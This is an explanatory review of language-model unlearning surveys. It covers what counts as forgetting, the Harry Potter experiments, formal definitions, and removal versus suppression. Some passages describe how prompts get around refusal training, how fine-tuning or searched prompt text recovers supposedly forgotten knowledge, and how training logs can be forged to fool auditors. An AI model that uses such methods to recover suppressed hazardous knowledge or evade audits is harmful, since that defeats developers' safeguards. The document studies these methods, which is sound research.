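# What surveys of language model unlearning say is to be forgotten

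## What a language model can be asked to forget

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model lose something it learned in training, without retraining it from scratch. Early work dealt with single records, such as one film rating or one sample of malicious code, in fairly small systems. Researchers now also use the term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where it covers some very different requests. A developer may want a model to lose a private address, a novel, everything about a certain person, the knowledge needed to make a pathogen, or a tendency to produce insults.

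### Training leaves no record of sources

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the web. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, selected collection of text, such as questions with good answers, and it turns the model into an assistant.

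Training keeps no record of which text contributed what to the model. A sentence about Hogwarts shifts the same weights as a sentence about tax law, and the size of each shift depends on where earlier sentences left the weights. Going back to the documents does not help much either. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* that a model's information about a person or an event usually comes from many texts in ways nobody can trace, and that the original training corpus is often no longer accessible.

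Most developers add safety fine-tuning, which here means all training after pretraining that aims at safer behaviour. This includes refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. A refusal shows only how the model responds to a prompt. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that refusal alone does not establish that anything has been removed from the model.

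### Where the word came from

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, used it for reverting the effects of a piece of training data on a model. Their three reasons were privacy, security and usability. Security was a concern because an attacker can slip bad samples into the training data of a malware detector. Their example of usability was a member of their laboratory who lent a laptop to a friend, who used it to search for a television show. The lab member then kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after deleting the search record. In each case they wanted the system to run afterwards as if the data had never existed.

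Retraining a model without the unwanted data makes it forget that data, but this can be slow. One JavaScript malware detector took over a day to retrain. Cao and Yang sped up forgetting by rewriting the learning algorithm so that the model depended only on a few sums over the training examples. To forget an example, the program subtracts its term from each sum and recomputes the model, which took less than a second for the same detector. This method can't be applied to language model pretraining, which has no such sums.

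Later papers often tie unlearning to Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The term "unlearning" is slightly older than the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016. Cao and Yang cited an earlier ruling by the EU's highest court on the "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Regulation first motivated the field, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and it shaped the field's vocabulary. A person asks for certain records to be erased, so the records are known in advance and everything else should be kept.

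The field still uses three terms from this setting. The forget set consists of the texts or prompts given to an unlearning method to represent what the model should lose. The retain set is the collection on which the model should not change. The retrained reference is the model that would result from training again without the forget set, and data deletion means making the existing model approximately indistinguishable from it. This reference is mostly hypothetical for a language model because retraining takes so much compute. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, put the pretraining of Llama2-7b, a fairly small model from Meta, at over 184,000 GPU-hours.

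In the 2015 setting, the forget set is identical to the unlearning target, which is what the model should lose. For language models, the two can differ. Xu and colleagues write that a request need not identify any training records, because a fact or capability may derive from records nobody can name. A forget set chosen for convenience can then miss much of the training data that contributed to that fact or capability.

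### Five kinds of target

The target closest to the original problem is a piece of training text. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) took 200-token passages that GPT-Neo, a family of open models, had seen in pretraining and that were fairly easy to extract from it. They then applied gradient ascent, which reverses training so that each update makes the passage less likely. They counted a passage as forgotten when two measures had fallen to the average for text the model had never seen. The first is how much of the true continuation the model produces when given longer and longer openings of the passage. The second is the share of tokens in the passage that the model's top guess gets right. Although the title refers to knowledge, both measures test for exact wording, so neither would detect that a model could still give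 the same private fact in other words.

A copyrighted work is a larger object, and Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, chose the Harry Potter novels.

The third kind of target is a concept or entity, such as a person, regardless of which texts the model learned it from. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) is an early example. Its method trains the model to be less likely to produce any output that the model itself would classify as containing the concept, without identifying which samples to remove. Yamashita and colleagues give a more precise definition. They write facts as triplets of subject, relation and object ("Harry Potter", "defeated", "Voldemort") and define a concept as all the triplets in which the target's name appears. They leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, for future work.

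The fourth kind of target is a hazardous capability. Li and colleagues wanted models to lose knowledge that would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and published a multiple-choice benchmark to measure the loss. They describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against such misuse, but a weak one, since attackers have found prompts that get around it. A model without the knowledge could not help even if such a prompt worked. The aim of capability removal is to make the model unable to do a class of tasks, regardless of which data taught it to do them. This has a drawback that deleting a single record does not, because defenders use much of the same science. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists, the unrestricted one.

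The last thing a model can be asked to forget is an unwanted behaviour. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) set out to unlearn toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition, using an automatic score of the model's own outputs as the training signal. Such behaviour can't be traced to a single document. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the fact that models are usually trained only to maximise the likelihood of raw pretraining text, so the whole corpus is responsible to some degree. In some of their runs, the sentiment to unlearn was positive. This is far from the kind of deletion people would request under Article 17, and it shows how much the meaning of "unlearning" had broadened in seven years.

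### "Forget Harry Potter"

One sentence can express several of the five targets at once, as does "forget Harry Potter", researchers' favourite example.

A lawyer for the publisher might mean that the novels should never have been in the training data. The forget set is then every copy of the seven books' text in the corpus, and unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like the retrained reference. That reference would still have trained on encyclopedia articles, film reviews and fan forums, so it would very probably name Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger as Harry's best friends. A model with no information about Harry Potter would fail to match it. The request also leaves open whether the forget set includes the many quotations from the books that appear on other people's pages.

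If the complaint is only that the model recites text, the forget set shrinks to the passages that the model can reproduce. The test of Jang and colleagues then applies almost unchanged. Given the opening of a chapter, the model should continue it no more accurately than it continues a book it has never seen. It may still summarise the plot and discuss the characters. The retrained reference could fail this test on the most famous lines, because many other pages quote them.

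A third person might want the model to forget the character altogether, wherever it learned of him. Because nobody can collect every text that mentions Harry Potter, Yamashita and colleagues prompt the model to generate facts and explanatory sentences about the target and use those as the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the model does not produce the name when given the facts without it ("Who defeated Voldemort?"), and does not produce "Hogwarts" when given the name and a relation ("Where did Harry Potter study?"). Facts that the user has already put in the prompt do not count against the model.

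Other papers have tried to set the boundary that this reading needs. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024), the method takes documents about a target as input, and the model should forget the target but keep every other concept in those documents. For example, it should forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach but still know about the town of Rantzau, which the text about him mentions. The boundary is harder to set for Harry Potter. The model should surely still know about King's Cross station, but it is less clear whether it should still know about J. K. Rowling.

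Finally, someone running a chatbot may only want it to stop talking about Harry Potter. This is suppression, meaning that the model stops showing knowledge it may still hold. The forget set is a list of questions about him, perhaps paired with polite refusals or claims of ignorance. Success is the share of these questions that the model declines to answer while it still answers others. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives an example of correct unlearning in which the model responds to a prompt about Hagrid by claiming never to have heard of him. Suppression is possible without changing the model's weights. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) told GPT-4 to act as a model trained to forget Harry Potter, and it answered that it was unable to provide information about "He Who Shall Not Be Named".

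The third and fourth readings have different goals, removing the knowledge and keeping the model from expressing it, but the tests do not distinguish them as clearly. Yamashita and colleagues state both of their conditions in terms of what the model should not output, so a sufficiently thorough refusal would satisfy them. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) also mixes the two readings. It defines its task as removing all knowledge of an entity, then describes its objective as suppressing that knowledge through uncertain or empty answers.

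### What Eldan and Russinovich did

Eldan and Russinovich state the first reading, treating the Harry Potter books as a subset of the training data and trying to approximate the effect of retraining on the rest. Gradient ascent would not achieve this. If a page of the novel contains "Hello. My name is" followed by "Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its ability to handle the phrase "my name is". And if the model gives "Ron" a very high probability as Harry's best friend, lowering that probability merely brings up "Hermione". They needed to replace each token with the one that a model without the books would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction and estimated in two ways.

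One way was to train the model further on the books, which gives a "reinforced" model with Harry Potter on its mind, so to speak. Tokens whose scores rise in the reinforced model are probably specific to the books, so the method pushes them down:

generic score = baseline score − α × max(0, reinforced score − baseline score)

The scores are the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, and α, which sets the strength of the push, was 5. On its own, this method failed even on basic prompts like the one about Harry's best friends, because names like Ron's already had nearly all the probability and reinforcement could hardly raise it further.

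The other way was to replace the names. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages of the books and had it list expressions peculiar to them, each with an ordinary substitute, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms. Harry became Jon, Ron became Tom, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball. They ran the translated text through the original model and recorded its prediction at each point. After "Harry Potter studies" the original model tends to predict "magic", but with an unknown name in place of Harry's, a word like "art" is more natural.

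They then fine-tuned the model on the original text, with its names intact, using these generic predictions, adjusted by the formula above, as the right answers. This was meant to cut the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic". Swapping the model's internal representation of "Harry" for that of "Jon" would have left the story in place under another name, and a user could have translated it back. A sentence could now begin with Harry and end with "my name is Jon", so they excluded repeat appearances of a replaced term from the training signal.

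Fine-tuning the model to forget the Harry Potter books took about 150 update steps and one GPU-hour. On 300 prompts designed to bring out familiarity with the books, the model's score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on common benchmarks dropped only a little. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the score went from 0.577 to 0.557. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director, and named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends.

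These answers are wrong by Eldan and Russinovich's stated goal, because a model that had not been trained on the novels would still know of Harry Potter from other sources. Eldan and Russinovich partly acknowledge this by listing the loss of the Wikipedia article on the books as an unwanted side effect, which they assume further fine-tuning could repair. Yet their forget set consisted of the books (2.1 million tokens) plus another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about them, and their tests treated any familiarity with the wizarding world as a failure. So their stated goal matches the first reading, but their data and tests are much closer to the third. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes their target as Harry Potter content regardless of where the model learned it, including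 from blog posts and news articles.

How much the leaks matter also depends on which reading one adopts. Eldan and Russinovich found a few, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and remarked that none required having read the books. That is a good defence under the first reading but not under the third. Shostack tried ten prompts on the published model. Two answers named Harry Potter outright, one of them explaining that "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter series "by Terry Pratchett", and two more came close. Ten informal prompts are too few to show how often this happens, but the answers contradict the claim in Eldan and Russinovich's abstract that the method effectively erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content.

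Shostack then asked what it would mean to remove a real person, using Russinovich himself as the example. If a prompt returns his name together with a fact about him, that looks like a clear failure. It is much less clear whether the model has failed if it is asked about the discoverer of the Sony rootkit (hidden software on music CDs, which Russinovich exposed) and leaves out his name but mentions *Windows Internals*, a book he co-wrote.

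## Formal definitions of unlearning and what they leave open

Under data deletion, Shostack's question about Russinovich has a definite answer, though finding it takes a lot of compute. Researchers would retrain the model without the forget set, ask it who discovered the Sony rootkit, and measure how often it mentions *Windows Internals*. The unlearned model should mention the book about as often, so nobody has to decide which facts identify a person. Formal definitions of unlearning express this comparison mathematically. The formulas in surveys of language model unlearning often omit it, so the same formula can describe either deleting a book or training a chatbot to refuse.

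### The comparison with a retrained model

D is the training data, the forget set F is the part of D to be unlearned, and R is the remaining data, D \ F. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the texts, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Train(R) therefore stands for the probability distribution over the models that training on R could produce. Unlearn(Train(D), F) is the distribution over the models produced by training on all of D and then applying an unlearning method.

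Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as equality between the two distributions, for every D and every F:

Unlearn(Train(D), F) = Train(R)

Someone who received models made by one of these procedures could never work out which one, however many models they examined. This is rarely attainable for a large model, so most work settles for an approximate version:

Dist( Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(R) ) ≤ τ

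Here Dist measures how far apart two distributions are, and τ is the tolerance. Yoon and colleagues accept many choices of Dist, including ones that compare how the models answer a set of prompts and ignore their weights. The only baseline they accept is retraining on D \ F.

The best-known choice comes from differential privacy, a way of guaranteeing that the result of a computation hardly depends on any one person's record. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

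Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

Pr[retrained model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in S] + δ

The set S can be all models with a given property, such as completing a certain private email correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of retrained models complete the email, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first line allows at most 2.3% of unlearned models to complete it, and the second line requires at least 1.7% to. An unlearning method that always removed the ability would therefore fail, because some retrained models have it. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning, as *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, explains.

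An early form of this guarantee appeared in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), which compares a model after one example is removed with a model that never trained on it. *Hard to Forget* (2021) explains how the guarantee works for linear models. Removal is inexact, so the algorithm adds random noise during training to hide the small differences that remain. These methods have not carried over to language models because they need the second derivatives of the training loss, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls intractable at that size.

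Some recent work, such as *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), relaxes the reference slightly. The comparison procedure need not be the developer's own training program, as long as some suitable procedure exists. The definition treats the forget set as private and the rest of the data as public.

Even the phrase "the model trained without F" is ambiguous, because a retraining run can either close up the gaps left by deleted examples or follow the original schedule with blanks in their place. Neither run uses the forgotten text, but their batches, random numbers and rounding differ. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) tried both on a model with 160 million weights, and the two gave different final weights for all four deletion requests. Abdullah X took the version with blanks as the target and reproduced it bit for bit in a model with 2.8 billion weights, after a request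 to delete a random 5% of the examples. This method needs the order of examples, random seeds and learning rates from the original run, and a copy of the model saved before the first deleted example, so it would not work if the developer had kept no such records. A request to delete many scattered examples also means repeating nearly the whole run.

### What the weights cannot prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer cannot use a model's new weights as evidence that it deleted something, because training with or without an example can lead to the same weights.

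One analogy compares training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. One friend wants a brick back, and another has lent an identical one that is still in the box. The builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. A builder who is good at painting doesn't need an identical spare, because they can paint another brick to match.

A neural network is trained on minibatches, small groups of examples from which the training program computes each update. The program averages the changes suggested by the individual examples, and different groups can have nearly the same average. Suppose a model's owner has logged the weights at every step and the minibatch used to get to the next one, and must now remove an example. For each step that used it, the owner searches for a minibatch without the example that would have moved the weights almost identically, and writes that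 minibatch into the log instead, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. An auditor who recomputes the steps will find small discrepancies, but some discrepancy is normal when a computation moves to other hardware. The log now describes a run that never used the example but ends in exactly the weights the owner had before.

Their proof uses the fact that averages over larger groups vary less. If the update from a single example has variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies at least t away from its mean is at most σ²/(bt²), which shrinks towards zero as b grows. Two large minibatches from the same source will therefore almost certainly give nearly the same update. They also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits, drawing many random minibatches without the example and keeping the best match.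 With 1,000 images per minibatch, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by about one millionth.

Known forging methods may not fool a careful auditor. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights vary when someone repeats the same training step in several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind language models. The errors of the known forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than this normal variation, so an auditor who sets the tolerance accordingly would catch them. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that finding a perfect forgery made of valid examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) contains a related proof that, under an assumption about the data, a randomly drawn example will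 almost never serve as a forgery, though one that an adversary engineers for the purpose still might.

These replies make a log harder to forge, but they do not make the final weights usable as evidence. Suliman and colleagues' auditor can recompute every step of the training run. Someone who has only the final weights has no steps to check, and most users of a commercial chatbot do not even have the weights. In that situation, Thudi and colleagues' conclusion holds that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure, by showing that a particular algorithm ran and letting outsiders check it. The (ε, δ) guarantee also describes a procedure, and Thudi and colleagues note that it still requires a check that the developer used the certified algorithm.

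### Formulas without the reference

Most language model developers cannot retrain for each unlearning request and did not set up their training runs for exact replay. Surveys therefore define unlearning by an objective, a quantity that a method should minimize.

The objective in Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, stays closest to the definitions above. They write p* for the outputs of the retrained reference and p for the outputs that a given method can produce. Unlearning then means finding

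the p that minimises distance(p, p*)

This definition considers only a model's outputs. Ren and colleagues explicitly allow methods that leave the weights unchanged and add text to the prompt. A model that still stored a whole novel would meet the definition if it answered every prompt as the retrained reference does. However, developers cannot train a model directly on this formula, because p* comes from a model that nobody has trained.

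Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, print a formula that a program can use:

minimise −(forget loss) + λ × (retain loss)

A loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a prompt x with continuation y, it is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. The loss is 0 if the model is certain of y, about 0.7 at a probability of one half, and about 4.6 at 1 in 100. The forget loss and retain loss are its averages over the forget set and the retain set. Training minimizes λ times the retain loss minus the forget loss, where λ sets how much the retain loss matters. The aim is to make the model's predictions as bad as possible on the forget set while keeping them good on the retain set. This objective does not include the retrained reference model.

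With λ at zero, this is plain gradient ascent. It needs no replacement for the text it removes, but it has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit. Lowering a probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the loss by 4.6, as much as lowering it from certainty to 1 in 100. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and found that the model's general performance soon fell to zero and that it produced gibberish. On the forget set, the model briefly became more like the retrained model, then less like it. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier, in which the gradient from each example stays just as strong after the classifier has stopped predicting that example's label.

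Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It adapts a common way of fine-tuning chatbots, in which people compare two answers to a prompt and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. NPO treats the text in the forget set as the rejected answer and has no preferred one. If p₀ is the probability that the model gave the text before unlearning, and p is the probability now, the objective is

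minimise (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). At the start p equals p₀, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. When β is 1 and the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02, and the program has almost stopped pushing on that text. As β approaches zero the multiplier stays at 1 throughout, which is gradient ascent again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower with NPO. On a benchmark of 200 invented authors, methods based on it were the first to give reasonable results when half of the data had to go.

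In NPO's formula, p₀ comes from the original model, which Zhang and colleagues call the "reference model", and not from the retrained reference. They want the unlearned model to behave like the retrained one, but their loss is lowest when p is zero, whereas a retrained model would give most ordinary sentences some probability. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop unlearning. Jang and colleagues stopped once the model predicted a passage no better than text it had never seen, which uses unseen text as a substitute for the retrained reference.

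### From forgetting to refusing

Liu and colleagues use a formula with a plus sign in front of both terms:

minimise average of −log p(a | x) over the forget set + λ × average of −log p(y | x) over the retain set

The letter a stands for the response the developer wants to a prompt x from the forget set. The model now learns to give a chosen response, so the first term cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the model always gives that response. Liu and colleagues leave the choice open. The response can be a refusal, an empty reply or a text with swapped words, such as Eldan and Russinovich's "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The formula as written does not cover gradient ascent and NPO, which Liu and colleagues mention as methods that need no chosen response. They do not claim that their formula is the only or best way to set up the problem.

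Liu and colleagues do not require the forget set to come from the model's training data, D. If a developer writes new prompts that were never in D, retraining without them just means training on D again, so exact deletion would require no change to the model. Their objective would still change the model a great deal.

Now take a company that wants its chatbot to decline requests for help with weapons. It collects harmful prompts, such as a question about how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and uses them as the forget set. For every one of them, it chooses the response "I can't help with that." For the retain set it takes ordinary questions with good answers. Putting these into the formula gives

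minimise average of −log p("I can't help with that." | harmful prompt) + λ × average of −log p(good answer | ordinary question)

The probability of the refusal is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its loss is the sum of their losses. Developers minimise this loss when they fine-tune a chatbot on prompts paired with model answers, so the first term is refusal training and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers.

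If every example has equal weight, λ is the ratio of ordinary questions to harmful prompts in the training set. Training on 4,000 ordinary questions and 1,000 harmful prompts is the same as setting λ to 4. A developer who had never heard of unlearning would minimise the same quantity by fine-tuning on a normal dataset that included some refusals.

This calculation doesn't include the instructions for growing the pathogen. Training makes the refusal more likely, and because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, the harmful reply becomes less likely. But the calculation only covers replies that lead from the prompt into the refusal, not what the model would write if its reply had already begun with "Sure, the first step is". The model may well still have the knowledge, so in the terms used here, a low loss shows suppression at most.

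The same formula serves other purposes if the developer fills it in differently:

| What the model should lose | Prompts in the forget set | Chosen response | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a novel | Openings of its passages | A continuation that a model without the novel might write | Passages from other books |
| A person, as a concept | Questions about the person | "I don't know", or invented facts | Questions about other people |
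| A hazardous capability | Requests for dangerous instructions | A refusal | Ordinary science questions |
| A habit of insulting users | Prompts that tend to provoke insults | A polite answer | Everyday conversation |

In the first row, each training step moves the model a little further from the novel's wording and towards the replacement. If the replacement is what the retrained reference would have written, the result approximates data deletion on those prompts. Eldan and Russinovich used generic predictions to try to estimate that text. The second row removes a concept just as gradually, at least from the answers. If the developer enters a refusal in the first row too, the model learns to decline to continue the novel, and the loss falls just as smoothly. These are all correct uses of the formula. Because the developer chooses the target, two papers can use the same formula for different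 goals.

### An example with invented numbers

The difference also affects how researchers score the result. Consider an example with invented numbers. A developer receives a request to delete a set of articles about a small town and writes 100 questions about facts in them. In this case, the developer can afford to retrain the model without the articles. The retrained model answers 30 of the questions correctly, because those facts also appear on other websites. The developer then tests two unlearned models. Model A answers 32 questions correctly, while Model B, which has learned to refuse anything about the town, answers 0.

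| | Correct answers | Rank if lower is better | Difference from the reference | Rank by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 2 |

If lower scores are better, model B wins, beating even the retrained reference by 30 points, although the reference is the only one of the three that never saw the articles. Yoon and colleagues make the same objection to scores that reward a model for failing to reproduce the original answers. A retrained model may still get some of those answers partly right, so a model that refuses every question behaves less like the retrained one.

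The objectives differ in the same way, assuming both models do equally well on the retain set. Li, Geng and colleagues' formula favours B if B's refusals make the true answers less probable than they are in A. Liu and colleagues' formula favours B if the chosen response is a refusal, and could favour A if the chosen responses imitate the retrained model. Ren and colleagues' formula favours A under most measures of distance. Yet they take it to imply that an unlearned model should give as little information about the forget set as possible, which would favour B. This follows only if the retrained model contains no information about the subject.

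The totals of 32 and 30 also do not show whether model A and the reference answer the same questions correctly. If they share 28 correct answers, they disagree on only 6 questions. If they share only 10, they disagree on 42, and model B, which disagrees with the reference on 30, is closer to it. Training also involves chance, so a second retrained model might answer 34 questions correctly instead of 30, and a gap of 2 would then mean little.

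A score of 32 is not better for every purpose. If the 100 questions were about growing a pathogen, the retrained reference's 30 correct answers would be failures, and the developer would want a score of 0 instead of one close to the reference's. If the model did score 0, the developer would still have to find out whether it can no longer answer or has only learned to decline.

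## Surveys that define the target as training data

Surveys of unlearning cover very different studies. One study may delete the biographies of invented authors from a model, while another tries to stop a model from helping with bioweapons. A survey can reasonably cover both, but its readers need to know when it uses a finding about biographies as evidence about bioweapons.

The coverage check tests whether the survey's definition fits the studies it cites. If unlearning means removing the influence of certain training texts, each cited study should have such texts as its target.

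The evidence check is whether the tests measure what the definition names. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues similarly require a comparison of studies to connect what each study set out to remove, the part of the system it changed and the outcome it tested. They treat deleting a record, suppressing a response and keeping the record from influencing later actions as separate outcomes, each needing its own evidence.

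The ranking check tests whether the survey ranks methods for different targets on one scale. In the small-town example, the model that refused every question came first by one standard and last by the other. A ranking that mixes the two standards doesn't show which method to use.

### Personal data

*Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman et al., 2023) starts from the legal right to erasure, which it describes as "the right to request personal data be deleted by organizations". Its unlearning target is therefore personal data, a narrower target than in most later surveys.

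In the history they give, even this target has two readings, suppression and deletion. Mario Costeja González searched for his name and found an old newspaper advertisement about him. He asked both the newspaper and Google to remove it, and both refused. His case led to the 2014 ruling that Cao and Yang cited, under which the search engine had to remove personal data on request. Google set up an online form and processed over 3.2 million requests in the next five years. When it grants one, it stops listing a page in the results for that person's name, but the page stays online, which is suppression in the terms used here. The GDPR then wrote the right into law as a right to erasure, which sounds much more like deletion.

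Google can remove entries from its search index, but a language model has no such index. Zhang and colleagues still argue that, like search engines, companies training these models should count as data controllers, the GDPR's term for those responsible for processing personal data.

Language models also produce personal data that nobody supplied. For a revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a late professor of medicinal chemistry, using the same prompts in two conversations. The two answers differed and both were wrong, with errors in the professor's publications and date of death. Zhang and colleagues note that such false statements need not come from false text in the training data, and that the right to erasure may apply to inaccurate data. Deleting data would do little for the professor's family, because a model retrained without any text about him could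 still produce a false date of death, and might well be more likely to.

They propose four technical solutions: differential privacy, machine unlearning, model editing and guardrails. Because they treat unlearning as only one of the four, they cover the others well without stretching the word. The four do quite different things. Differential privacy works during training and, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not carry out a later request to remove something. Model editing replaces one association with another, such as a wrong date with the right one. Guardrails check prompts or answers without changing the model.

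Zhang and colleagues report that they could easily get models to reproduce memorised personal data, sometimes without asking about the person. This shows that the problem exists, but it doesn't test any of the four solutions. Ranking them would first require choosing an interpretation of the right to be forgotten, because a reliable guardrail might fully satisfy a request for delisting but do nothing for a request for erasure.

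### Two targets that are standards of success

*Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (Xu, 2024) covers the whole field, from ordinary classifiers to chatbots. (A different Xu is the lead author of the 2026 survey.) Under its definition, unlearning should produce a model whose weights and performance are as similar as possible to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Such a model "behaves as though it has no knowledge of the unlearning dataset".

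Xu also has a section on the targets of machine unlearning, which lists two, exact unlearning and approximate unlearning. Both describe how well a model should forget, not what it should forget, such as private records or copyrighted books.

The entry for approximate unlearning also conflicts with the definition. Xu's goal here is for the model's output to contain no sensitive data, and the model's distribution need not match that of the retrained model. Xu lists one drawback as private data possibly remaining in the model. So a method that only hides the data could reach this goal, and only one of the two "targets" requires deleting data.

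Several of the studies that Xu cites have no unlearning dataset in the sense of the definition. Partitioned Contrastive Gradient Unlearning reduces bias in models that fill in blanks in a text. It uses pairs of contrasting sentences to find and adjust the weights most responsible for a bias, mainly one that links gender and profession. Another method adds and subtracts small sets of trained weights, for purposes that include making a model less toxic. A third removes neurons that matter more for a chosen capability than for the model's overall performance. Nobody knows which training texts to leave out so that a model would have no gender bias, so there is no retrained model to approximate.

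The definition does not cover in-context unlearning, for a simpler reason. The method adds examples to the prompt that pair the material to be forgotten with wrong answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the definition requires them to move closer to those of a retrained model. Xu concedes that the effect may last for only one conversation and that the model still contains the sensitive or harmful material, but makes in-context unlearning one of the two main categories of language model unlearning.

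Some of the measures Xu lists fit the definition of the target as training data, such as the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on the forget set. Xu also warns that low accuracy on the forget set does not show whether the sensitive data has gone. But Xu reports no comparison with a retrained model for the studies of bias, toxicity and capabilities. Xu also reports that the bias method reduced related biases. That is desirable if the target is a behaviour, but under data deletion a change that spreads beyond the forget set would be damage.

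Xu compares families of methods but doesn't rank individual methods by score. Xu calls parameter merging, the family that includes the toxicity and neuron-removal studies, "the most practical and effective" for models already in use, mainly because it needs little or no further training, but also calls its effectiveness debatable. A hospital that has to delete a patient's records from a model would learn very little from a study in which subtracting weights made another model less toxic.

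### Removal and suppression

Ren and colleagues define unlearning by its effect on the model's outputs, which should be "as if the model had never encountered" the data to be forgotten. They sort methods by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge or the traces that training left. Suppression-intended methods are meant to keep the knowledge out of the output, though the model may still hold it.

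| Intention | Where the method acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Weights | Gradient ascent and its variants, including negative preference optimisation and ascent on selected passages or tokens |
| Removal | Weights | Fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original |
| Suppression | Weights | Fine-tunes the model on refusals, on wrong answers, or towards the next most likely word |
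| Suppression | Prompt | Adds misleading examples or confidentiality instructions, or distorts the numerical form of the prompt |
| Suppression | Internal representations | Redirects or switches off the patterns linked to the forget set, adds a small module, or prunes neurons |
| Suppression | Output | Lowers the scores of words that a helper model, trained to remember the forget set, would choose |

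The survey defines unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, but it compares only outputs, so it can include the methods in the last four rows. A suppression method can even come closer to meeting this definition than a removal method does. To distort prompts, for example, developers train a classifier to detect questions about the forgotten material, then tune the distortion until the answers resemble those of a model that was never trained on it. Gradient ascent, a removal method, is not designed to match such a model's answers.

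Ren and colleagues also give a practical reason. No theory guarantees removal from a language model, and no experiment can conclusively verify it. They argue that for many commercial uses, it may be enough that the model does not reproduce the material under expected conditions of use.

The sorting does not always follow the designers' stated intentions. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method appears on the suppression side, among the methods that train on wrong answers, although they set out to approximate retraining without the books. The method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, which pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction, is also there, although Li and colleagues wanted to remove the hazardous knowledge. Both methods are classified more by how they work, and perhaps by what they can achieve, than by what their designers intended.

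Ren and colleagues mostly conclude that the removal methods also suppress knowledge instead of removing it. After gradient ascent on data about invented authors, a model made up answers to full questions but answered correctly when given only part of a question. In another study, an automated search for text to append to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the weights. These are failures by the survey's definition, since a model that had never read about the invented authors would not have answered correctly.

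Other experiments show that a little fine-tuning on related but harmless text, or on independent facts, can bring back the forgotten material. The definition covers only the model's outputs without further training, so a model could meet it perfectly and still fail these tests. The results are evidence about removal in the stricter sense.

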